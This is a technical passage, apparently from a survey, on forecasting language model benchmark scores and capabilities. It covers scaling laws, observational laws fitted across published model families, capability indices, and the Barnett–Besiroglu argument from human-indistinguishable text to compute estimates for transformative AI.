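For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. The curve is S-shaped, though it has only two constants. For example, if α is 0.2 and a model scores 40% on a four-option test, successive tenfold increases in compute should raise the score to 52%, 65% and 75%.

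OpenAI had used a similar formula for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues' summary of the model's 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a power law to the mean logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and extrapolated it from runs with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Results on single problems did not always improve steadily, even when the overall trend was smooth. The logarithm of zero is not finite, so such a fit can only use problems that the small models solve at least occasionally.

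Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs that used up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 1.5 percentage points in one comparison and 2.0 in another. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points on the same data, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors compounding from one step to the next.

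Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, the average error was more than 30 points. The two results may not conflict, because the groups used different formulas, and a direct law that works at 6.7 times the fitted compute might not work at 200 times, the gap the ladder forecasts covered.

The direct law also assumes that the training recipe stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that among published base models, whose recipes differ, those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less.

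### Forecasting during the run

Two replies from 2026 use the beginning of a training run to predict how it will end. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted formula with a small neural network. The network takes the scores a model has reached so far and the probabilities the model gives to the words of a sample text, and it predicts a range of likely scores later in the run. Hu and colleagues trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

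In the tests, the network received the first 20% of a new run and predicted scores for the rest, up to five times the compute used in that first part. Some of these runs were of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic (sigmoid) curves that relate accuracy to average loss, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using the earlier scores, and the rest came from using the loss on individual tokens. Adding average loss to the earlier scores did not improve the predictions.

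The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with 77.6% of the true scores falling within its 80% ranges. It did slightly better on 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training than on the others. Fitting a separate curve to each task cannot produce predictions for tasks that were left out.

Patel and colleagues tried their token-based measures on the same problem. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, then predicted its scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. On ten multiple-choice tests, the typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute. Their method had the lowest error on only five of the ten tests, but its errors were never very large, while each of the other methods was off by more than 10 points at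 least twice.

Like Howe's forecasts of induction, both methods need the target run to be under way, so they can't help a developer decide whether to start it.

### Tests on which small models still guess

Forecasts are hardest when every available model scores at chance. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, a model that guesses gets 25% on average, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If three small models score 24%, 26% and 25%, their scores are consistent with a sigmoid that starts to rise at ten times the compute, one that starts to rise at a thousand times, or no rise at all.

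Most of the successful forecasts avoided scores near chance. Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tests because at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points on each. They report that adding tests near chance, such as MMLU, did not invalidate their results, which concern the average score across tests. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They found that extrapolation became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which varied by test. When they trained models on web text alone, scores on the code and mathematics tests stayed at chance, so there was no trend to fit.

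In multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompt usually lists the options and the model replies with a letter, which models can't do reliably until they have several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues instead compared the model's loss on the text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as its answer. Progress is measurable in much smaller models with this format. Bhagia and colleagues have only preliminary results for the letter format, and say its scores are harder to extrapolate from their small models.

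Hu and colleagues don't report separate results for tasks at chance. Of their 66 tasks, 57 are MMLU subjects, so the average mostly reflects MMLU. On MMLU, the logistic curves had an error of 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average score from the training runs. The neural network's error was 2.0 points. But a small average error doesn't show that a method can predict a sudden rise. If a score stays flat for nearly the whole run, a forecast of no change is almost always right, even though it misses the jump.

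Patel and colleagues' measures come closest to detecting progress before benchmark scores improve. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a fairly high probability to the next step of a worked solution. In one experiment, Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would perform. Their best measure ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking by the small models' test scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute to be as accurate, because those scores were often close to chance.

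They could also extrapolate such measures on six hard reasoning tests, to about four times the training used in their fit. But converting a predicted measure into a score requires some models that already score above chance, and Patel and colleagues say they have not shown that accuracy on hard reasoning tests can be extrapolated.

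## Observational scaling laws across published models

A developer whose small models all score at chance on a test has no trend to extrapolate, but other developers' models may already do better on it, and anyone can evaluate the public ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted scaling laws to about a hundred published models without training any themselves. The main obstacle is that two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability, because developers use different data and methods. Ruan and colleagues therefore predict the score on a hard task from scores on standard benchmarks, and relate those benchmark scores to compute separately for each family of models.

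### Three equations

A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each model, B is the list of its benchmark scores, C its training compute, and Y its score on the harder task, between 0 and 1. Three equations connect them:

1. S = γB. The capability vector S is a short list of numbers, usually three, that summarises the benchmark scores. Each number is a weighted sum of the scores, and γ contains the weights.
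2. S = θ_f × log C + ν_f. Within family f, each number in S rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The rate is θ_f and the starting level is ν_f.
3. ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = β·S + α. A weighted sum of the numbers in S determines the score on the harder task. The score therefore follows a sigmoid.

Only the equation for compute depends on the family. All models share γ, β and α, so a model from any developer can help fit them. Within one family, the equations combine into a sigmoid in log compute, which is an ordinary scaling law for benchmark scores.

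The weights in γ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models (the first component), then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Ruan and colleagues applied it to 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Within each family they compared, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). The fit was generally looser for the other two.

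### Two families of different efficiency

One of the fitted formulas predicts scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, for models that write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Written in terms of benchmark scores between 0 and 1, it is:

P = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-Challenge − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

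The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−P)). For Llama 2 models, Ruan and colleagues also fitted P to compute and got 2.04 × log₁₀(C/10^21) − 5.53. Solving this for C gives the compute at which a Llama 2 model would match any other model. The table applies both formulas to the benchmark scores of two families:

| Model | Training compute (10^23 FLOP) | P | Predicted GSM8K score | Equivalent Llama 2 compute (10^23 FLOP) |
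|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.84 | −1.64 | 16% | 0.80 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.4 | 0.42 | 60% | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 1.7 | 0.05 | 51% | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | 13 | 1.40 | 80% | 25 |

The smaller Qwen model used twice as much training compute as the smallest Llama 2 model, but it matches a Llama 2 model trained with more than six times the smallest one's compute. The Qwen family is therefore about three times as efficient at that size. Its advantage shrinks to a factor of about two for the 72-billion-parameter model, because P rises by only about 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute in the Qwen family, compared with 2 in the Llama 2 family.

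Differences between families can be much larger. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but its benchmark scores imply only 9% on GSM8K. A Llama 2 model could match it with about a tenth of the compute. A curve fitted to compute alone would rank BLOOM well above the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, when BLOOM should rank below it.

### Emergent tasks and agents

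Ruan and colleagues tested the method on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. They fitted the law to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict the scores of the 30 models with more. The main tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. On the arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores, so the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and left GSM8K out of the benchmarks.

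On all four tasks, the scores followed a smooth sigmoid, and the capability vector predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute or model size did. In several cases, the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. The original curves may have looked like jumps partly because they had so few points. A steep but smooth rise looks sudden when it is plotted with five models spread over several orders of magnitude.

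The method was less successful on two tasks. Few of the weaker models could answer the Persian questions at all, which widened the uncertainty range. On a task that involved writing words in the phonetic alphabet, the stronger models departed from the predicted curve. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their benchmarks covered that skill well.

They also predicted results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test models on tasks that take a series of actions. They held out the best tenth of the models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard), and predictions from much weaker models came close to the true scores. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had a high fitted weight on both, which suggests programming ability matters a great deal for agents. But one or two models are a small test, and when the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the law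 somewhat underestimated their scores.

The same approach can estimate how much a prompting technique will help stronger models. According to the fitted curves, chain-of-thought prompting raises the GSM8K score from about 6% to 17% at the compute of Llama 2 7B, and from 17% to 61% at ten times that compute. Someone who tested the technique only on the small model would greatly underestimate how much it helps stronger ones. Such studies can also be done with fewer models, since a well-chosen set of 12 gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

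### The preregistered test

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. By September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the formulas for the emergent tasks extrapolated accurately to these models. The forecasts for GSM8K were reasonable, though "a bit off" for models that answered without writing out their reasoning. The capability vector still predicted performance better than training compute did.

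Because the researchers published the formulas in advance, they couldn't have tuned them to fit the new models. But the formulas took the new models' own benchmark scores as input, so each model had to be trained and benchmarked before the prediction could be made. The test therefore supports the equation that links S to the harder task, but it doesn't show whether S could have been predicted from the planned compute. Ruan and colleagues say that their laws are mainly for studying models after training and don't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining.

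An observational law is therefore most useful when a test is expensive and the model already exists. Researchers could run a few cheap benchmarks on the model and estimate its score on the expensive test. To forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet, they also need its family's efficiency, which they can only measure on other members of the family or assume.

### Sloth: one small model per family

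Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced what a forecaster needs to know about a new family to a single small model. Their name for the method is short for "Skills Scaling Laws". They describe a model by a few hidden skills, each of which depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

skill k = a_(f,k) + b_k log N + c_k log D + d_k log N × log D

Only the constant a_(f,k) differs between families. It reflects everything that makes a family better or worse at the same size, such as data quality and post-training. All families share b, c and d, so a larger model and more data are assumed to help every family equally. The score on each benchmark is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the skills, with an allowance for guessing.

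The researchers fitted Sloth to 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. In the main test, they used only the smallest model in a family to estimate that family's constants, then predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that fitted each benchmark separately, and it often beat laws based on compute. They also left out Llama 3 70B, predicted its skills from the other models, and used those skills to predict its HumanEval score with what they call decent accuracy.

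Sharing the rates between families can cause errors. In the example above, a forecaster who knew only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed that P would rise with compute as fast as it does for Llama 2 would predict a GSM8K score of 87% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The prediction from the larger model's own benchmark scores is 80%. Sloth estimates the rates from many families, so its errors may be smaller, but a forecaster still can't tell from one small model whether its family improves unusually fast or slowly.

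Sloth treats parameters and data separately, so it can also distinguish between runs that divide the same compute differently between the two. The skill that the researchers labelled "reasoning" depended mainly on model size, while "knowledge" depended on both size and the amount of data. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on examples of following instructions, affected the "instruction following" skill more than size or data did. If these results hold up, models in the same family could have different mixes of skills even when trained with the same compute.

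### The best score at a given compute

Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models at a given pretraining compute fall below, rather than the average score. Averages over published models mix good and bad training methods, but a developer planning a run, or a regulator worried about it, may care more about the best result achievable with a given amount of compute. The fitted curve is a sigmoid in log compute, and the fit penalizes a model above the curve about 49 times as much as one the same distance below it.

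The study used thousands of results from public leaderboards and new evaluations of about 2,400 further models. At 10^24 FLOP, the attainable scores were 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH collection; and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To test whether such figures last, they fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, up to March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The curve for MATH kept moving up. In a related fit, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise may reflect longer training, since the comparison holds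 parameters fixed but not compute. Still, a safe level of compute for mathematics estimated from the early models would have been badly wrong.

The stability of the other curves doesn't show that they extrapolate to larger runs, because Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only at levels of compute that earlier models had already covered. Accounting for compute also made the boundary only modestly more accurate. Averaged over benchmarks and periods, the share of models below the curve missed its target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The curve also describes only the methods that developers have already used, and the researchers acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the whole curve.

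### Capability indices

Other researchers summarise each model with a single number. The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In its basic form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1/(1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is now the model's capability and not its compute, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b controls how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a_b is 0.1, a model 20 points more capable scores 88%.

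The fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Two models' capability estimates can be compared even if the models never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. This matters over long periods, because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and old models score near zero on new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, uses the resulting trend to make simple forecasts, estimate the rate of algorithmic progress and look for sudden accelerations, such as those that might occur if AI began to automate AI research.

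An index is an average, like the pretraining loss, so it is a reasonable basis for forecasting general progress but a weak one for forecasting a particular skill.

### What the components measure

A capability vector depends on the benchmarks that go into it. The 97% figure describes variation in eight chosen scores and can't be extended to skills that none of them tests. Two models can have identical vectors even if all virology was removed from the training data of only one. The 77 models in the analysis also range from fewer than 100 million parameters to more than 100 billion. Nearly every benchmark score improves over such a range, so it is not surprising that one component explains most of the variation.

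The fitted weights can also be hard to interpret as skills. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd, a test of pronoun resolution in several languages, has by far the largest weight (34), while MMLU has a weight of only 2. With everything else equal, a gain of 3 percentage points on XWinograd would raise the predicted subtraction score from 50% to 74%. Resolving pronouns presumably doesn't help much with subtraction, so XWinograd probably just happens to separate the kinds of models that can subtract from those that can't. Such a formula may predict well as long as new models resemble the old ones, but fail when a developer combines skills in a new way.

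Developers can also raise benchmark scores without raising general ability to the same extent. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the growing practice of using knowledge of the tests when training a model. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data without including any from the test itself. This is legitimate, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. On MMLU, newer models seemed to make better use of compute than older ones. After the researchers gave every model the same further training on similar questions, old and new models followed the same scaling law, and scores began to rise at a much smaller scale.

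This finding complicates the equation for compute in particular, because part of a model family's apparent efficiency may come from preparation for the tests. That may be true of Qwen1.5's apparent threefold advantage, although the MMLU result doesn't establish it. If a developer prepares its models for the standard benchmarks but not for the harder task, the law will predict too high a score on the harder task. If the developer prepares them for both, the prediction may hold even though the underlying ability has not improved. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the training data.

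The main component may not be an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) borrows from psychology the requirement that a test should measure what it claims to measure. If several tests measure mathematical ability, their scores should agree with one another, and more closely than they agree with scores on history or geography tests. Otherwise there is little evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

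In a thesis, Kearns analysed 4,395 public models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The first principal component always explained at least 73% of the variation and rose with the number of parameters, so Kearns concludes that it is a proxy for model size. Kearns proposes an alternative that includes model size explicitly and allows part of each score to be specific to one test, for instance because of an unusual answer format. This produced three large factors instead of one dominant one. Each rose with size, but they applied to different groups of tasks, such as those that require keeping track of several moving objects.

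The evidence for this criticism is mixed. When Kearns predicted the best scores on tasks left out of the analysis, the alternative had a mean squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Adjusting for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. The shared factor therefore seems to contain more than size, though some of the remainder could come from differences in training data, which the number of parameters doesn't reflect.

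It may not matter whether the first component is an ability or a proxy for scale when predicting scores on similar tests, but it matters more when forecasting which skills a planned model will have. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to principal components, the top three explained about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute. A forecaster who knows only the planned compute can therefore estimate a model's overall performance, but has little basis for predicting where it will be unusually strong or weak.

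## From reducible loss to human-level performance: the distinguishability argument

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimate how much text a model could write before an expert noticed that no human had written it. If the model could write a whole scientific paper without being detected, they argue, it must be about as good at the task as the scientists it imitates. Barnett named this method the Direct Approach because it derives the required compute directly from a scaling law. The method doesn't use benchmarks, so unlike forecasts of benchmark scores, it doesn't need models that already do better than chance.

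### The perfect judge

Imagine a judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the model are to write each next token. The judge reads a text that one of them wrote, starting with even odds. If a human would write the next token with probability 0.02 and the model with probability 0.01, the odds that a human wrote the text double. The judge reads on until the odds reach 9 to 1 for either author, which is 90% confidence.

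On a logarithmic scale, the evidence from successive tokens adds up. Each token contributes ln(p/q), where p is the human's probability and q the model's. Over human text, the average of ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the reducible loss if the scaling law's floor really is the entropy of the text. The reducible loss is then the average amount of evidence per token. For Chinchilla, with a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, the calculation is as follows:

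1. The judge stops when the log odds reach ln 9, or 2.20, in favour of either author.
2. At 90% confidence, the judge is right nine times out of ten. The average log odds in favour of the true author at the end are therefore 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76.
3. Each token contributes 0.25 on average, so the judge needs about 1.76/0.25, or 7 tokens.

Real judges don't know these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert needs more tokens than the perfect judge by a constant factor, called the slowdown. With a slowdown of 50, the expert needs about 350 tokens, or roughly 300 words. A model's k-performance is the average number of tokens a judge needs to tell its output from a human's. In chess, where a sample is a move, a model with a k-performance of 250 against a grandmaster would be very hard to recognise, since few games last that long.

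The calculation also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and that one long enough sample represents the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that this is only an approximation. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a limit that doesn't require this assumption. If a judge sees k tokens and the divergence is d nats per token, the rate at which the judge calls the model's text artificial can exceed the rate for human text by at most √(kd/2). For a judge who classifies each kind of text correctly 90% of the time, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With d = 0.25, that judge must see more than five tokens, so seven is a reasonable figure.

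Cao and Vempala also prove that training on next-token loss removes such differences over longer passages. If a judge can recognise the model's text, lowering the probability of the passages that the judge flags improves the model. So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by the corresponding amount, no judge below a certain size can recognise the text. The proof covers recurrent networks and assumes that training finds the best network of each size, so it doesn't show how much compute training would take.

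### From the length of a text to training compute

At 90% confidence, a judge with slowdown s needs K = 1.76 × s / (reducible loss) tokens. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, the Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of about 1070/C^0.154, as Liu (2024) calculates in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. Combining the two gives the compute needed for a text of K tokens to pass as human:

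C = (1070 × K / (1.76 × s))^(1/0.154)

The exponent, 1/0.154, is about 6.5, so doubling the length of the text takes about 90 times as much compute, and making it ten times as long takes about three million times as much.

Barnett and Besiroglu apply this to transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines as AI whose wide use would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution. They polled Epoch's staff on the two unknowns. The 15th and 85th percentiles were 9.85 and 289 for the slowdown, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for the required length. The middle values are about 53 and 21,000. For comparison, Epoch AI puts a typical scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens. The table applies the formula to these values and gives the compute in FLOP:

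| Length that must pass as human | Slowdown 9.85 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,129 tokens | 2 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 21,000 tokens | 5 × 10^39 | 9 × 10^34 | 1 × 10^30 |
| 141,714 tokens | 1 × 10^45 | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^35 |

The estimates span twenty orders of magnitude. The highest and lowest each combine two unlikely values, but even if the two unknowns are independent, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which was based on comparisons with the brain, for covering more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own range is not much narrower, because with an exponent of 6.5, a tenfold uncertainty about human judges becomes a three-million-fold uncertainty about compute.

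Barnett reached a narrower range more informally in the blog post *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. One can estimate the length of text that Chinchilla can write coherently, perhaps a tweet but not a short blog post, and choose the slowdown that matches. Assuming 2022 algorithms, this kind of reasoning led Barnett to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and a "hard upper bound" of about 10^40.

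### Why the estimate is an upper bound

A model can be competent and still be distinguishable from a human. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that plays Go very well but not like a human. They therefore treat the compute needed for perfect imitation as an upper limit on how much a developer might need, and don't expect developers to build transformative AI by imitation.

Text can also be recognisable for reasons unrelated to skill. Programs that generate text from a language model usually discard the least likely tokens at each step. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates that typical settings would exclude 8 to 18% of the tokens that human writers choose. A perfect judge reading human text would therefore need only about 6 to 12 tokens, on average, to reach one that the program could not have produced, however capable the underlying model was. The paper also finds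 that low detectability is a poor guide to how readers judge a text's quality.

Imitating a text can also be harder than writing it. Cao and Vempala's example is a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Its author could have picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number. If human text contains many such passages, imitating it perfectly would require abilities well beyond its authors', and the bound would be much too high.

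Epoch AI later tried to turn the bound into an estimate by multiplying each value's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. This reduces 10^35 to about 10^32. Epoch AI reasoned that the bound was probably only a few orders of magnitude too high, but no measurement supports the exact fraction.

### Is the fitted floor the entropy of text?

One reader of Barnett's post objected that a scaling law's floor is just the loss that a particular architecture, training method and dataset approach in the limit. Barnett agreed, but replied that the floor should equal the entropy of the text if the networks are flexible enough to represent any pattern in it. He conceded that real models probably fall short of this, for example because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, argued that the floor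 can be estimated only together with the formula's four other constants, which leaves a lot of freedom in the fit.

The objection is serious because the method needs such a small reducible loss. In the middle case of the table, the reducible loss must fall to 1.76 × 53/21,000, or 0.0044 nats. The floors in the two published fits to the Chinchilla data differ by about 30 times that amount. Using the refitted exponents and starting from the refitted reducible loss of 0.16 lowers the compute for the middle case from about 10^35 to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

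A floor above the true entropy would be a more serious problem. Suppose an architecture can never get closer than 0.05 nats to the entropy of the text. The perfect judge would then recognise any such model after about 35 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would do so after about 1,900. The human judge would therefore recognise a 21,000-token text as the model's however much compute was used, and the argument would give no upper bound. One could not detect this problem from the loss curve, just as one cannot detect missing skills from it in the quantization model.

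Other estimates of entropy don't settle the question. Liu converts the Chinchilla floor to 0.54 bits per character and compares it with estimates from guessing games and text compression, which cluster around 0.8. But at Liu's 4.5 characters per token, 0.8 bits per character is about 2.5 nats per token, which is higher than Chinchilla's total loss. Entropy can't exceed the loss on the same text, so either the estimates are for less predictable text or the conversion is wrong. Liu suspects the tokeniser is the cause. Most of the other estimates are also only upper limits on the entropy.

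A different objection to treating the floor as human level is that people are bad at predicting text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that they do worse than language models, so a model that only matched people at prediction would be weak. Barnett replied that the method has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens. This seems right, because the method's standard is text that can't be distinguished from human writing, and people meet that standard even though most of them can't guess a stranger's next word.

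Readers also asked why loss on web text should determine how well a model writes scientific papers, since average loss can fall without the model improving at science. Barnett accepted this objection and said that no scaling law for scientific text was available. Such a law would have its own irreducible loss, which would raise the same doubts about what it means.

### Measuring the slowdown

Sempere found the constant slowdown "irritating" because judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it. Barnett and Besiroglu's report contains a partial answer, an alternative model in which judges notice only a fixed fraction of the evidence. Noticing 2% of the evidence has the same average effect as a 50-fold slowdown, and judges can't correct for evidence they never noticed. But Sempere suspects that people also misread evidence, mistaking signs of a machine for signs of a human.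 A judge who does this can become confident in the wrong answer, and reading more text may not help.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. The researchers would compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number a perfect judge would need, and check whether the ratio was the same for different kinds of text. Nobody seems to have published results. The experiment would be hard to run because, as Liu points out, nobody can calculate how likely a human is to write a given passage. Liu suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities are known.

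The closest published test is older than the proposal. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, showed people 16 tokens of a text, asked whether a human or a computer had written it, and doubled the length until they reached 192 tokens. The artificial texts came from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Untrained online workers did no better than guessing. University students who had first worked through ten examples did better, but the way the texts were generated mattered, and it affected the students differently from an automatic classifier:

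| Tokens the generator could choose from | Students' accuracy at 192 tokens | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 most likely | 64% | 88% |
| The most likely, up to 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| All | 71% | 79% |

Restricting the generator to the 40 most likely tokens made its text hardest for the students to recognise and easiest for the classifier. This is evidence against a constant slowdown, because the ratio between human and ideal performance evidently depends on the text. It also depends on the judge, as the online workers' results show.

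Liu made a rough estimate of the slowdown from "Human or Not?", an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading roughly 30 to 50 tokens, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu assumed the bots were as good as GPT-4, for which the Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of 0.14. Together, these figures give a slowdown of 5 to 14. But players could ask their partners questions, which should make bots easier to recognise than in a test where the judge only reads.

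The same calculation gives a very different result for the students. An accuracy of 71% after 192 tokens corresponds to 0.0047 nats per token. By the Chinchilla formula, the GPT-2 network's limited size alone adds 0.39 nats to its loss, so the slowdown would be about 80 or more. Both figures are crude, but a slowdown of 80 instead of 10 would lower the compute needed for a text of a given length by a factor of nearly a million.

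Ordinary readers seem unable to distinguish news articles by more recent models from those by humans. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about articles by humans and by six language models, and could not reliably tell them apart. Trained experts might do better, but if untrained readers can serve as the judges, a model can pass the test without being nearly as competent as the argument requires.

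### Errors that cost little loss

Suppose a model writes like an expert but has a one in 10,000 chance at each token of making a blunder that no expert would make. This takes 0.01% of the probability away from sensible continuations, so it raises the loss on human text by only 0.0001 nats per token. In a 21,000-token paper, however, the model would make about two such blunders, and one could be a false step in the central proof.

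The target in the middle case, 0.0044 nats, is 44 times larger. A model could meet it and still make about 90 blunders in the paper. The calculation allows this because a judge with a slowdown of 53 overlooks nearly all of them. If real experts notice a false step much more readily than an odd choice of words, they will reject the paper, and a single slowdown doesn't describe how they judge. If they also overlook the blunders, they will accept a paper that is wrong.

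Part of the problem is that the loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while a judge reading the model's text needs to know how likely a human would have been to write it. These correspond to two different divergences, which Liu assumes are about equal once the model is close to human. In the example, the first is 0.0001 nats and the second is infinite, because no human expert would ever write the blunder.

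Sempere noted, as a smaller, technical problem, that some giveaways are rare but obvious. The calculation assumes that the judge stops almost exactly at 90% confidence, but one such giveaway could take the judge from uncertainty to near certainty. Sempere did not expect this to affect the estimate much. That may be true for the length of text that passes, but the problem matters much more for competence, since a long proof or program can fail because of one mistake.

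### Does indistinguishable mean competent?

Barnett justifies the link by arguing that any defect in a model's competence would help a judge recognise the model's writing. This requires a judge who can detect the defect. A model could write a paper reporting a plausible but invented measurement, and a judge with perfect knowledge of how scientists write might be unable to tell without repeating the experiment. Barnett's post excludes this case by assuming that the papers are not fraudulent. When a reader objected that science requires observing the world, Barnett agreed and described the real target as human-level reasoning over long texts.

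Important papers also go beyond everything published before them, so one reader suspected that the method measures only the ability to restate known results coherently. Another proposed a stricter test, in which a model given only what Newton knew before he discovered the laws of motion would have to discover them itself. Barnett replied that models such as GPT-3.5 already wrote new poems and seemed to be learning to do what human writers do instead of copying text.

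The length of a finished paper may also be a poor measure of the reasoning behind it, because discovering an equation may require keeping track of many more ideas than writing it down. If the reasoning is ten times as long as the paper, the formula's estimate of the required compute is about three million times as large.

### The bound in December 2026

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives GPT-4's training compute as about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It also cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Without reliable figures for the strongest models of late 2026, we can extrapolate these rates from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute, equivalent to roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP with the algorithms of early 2023.

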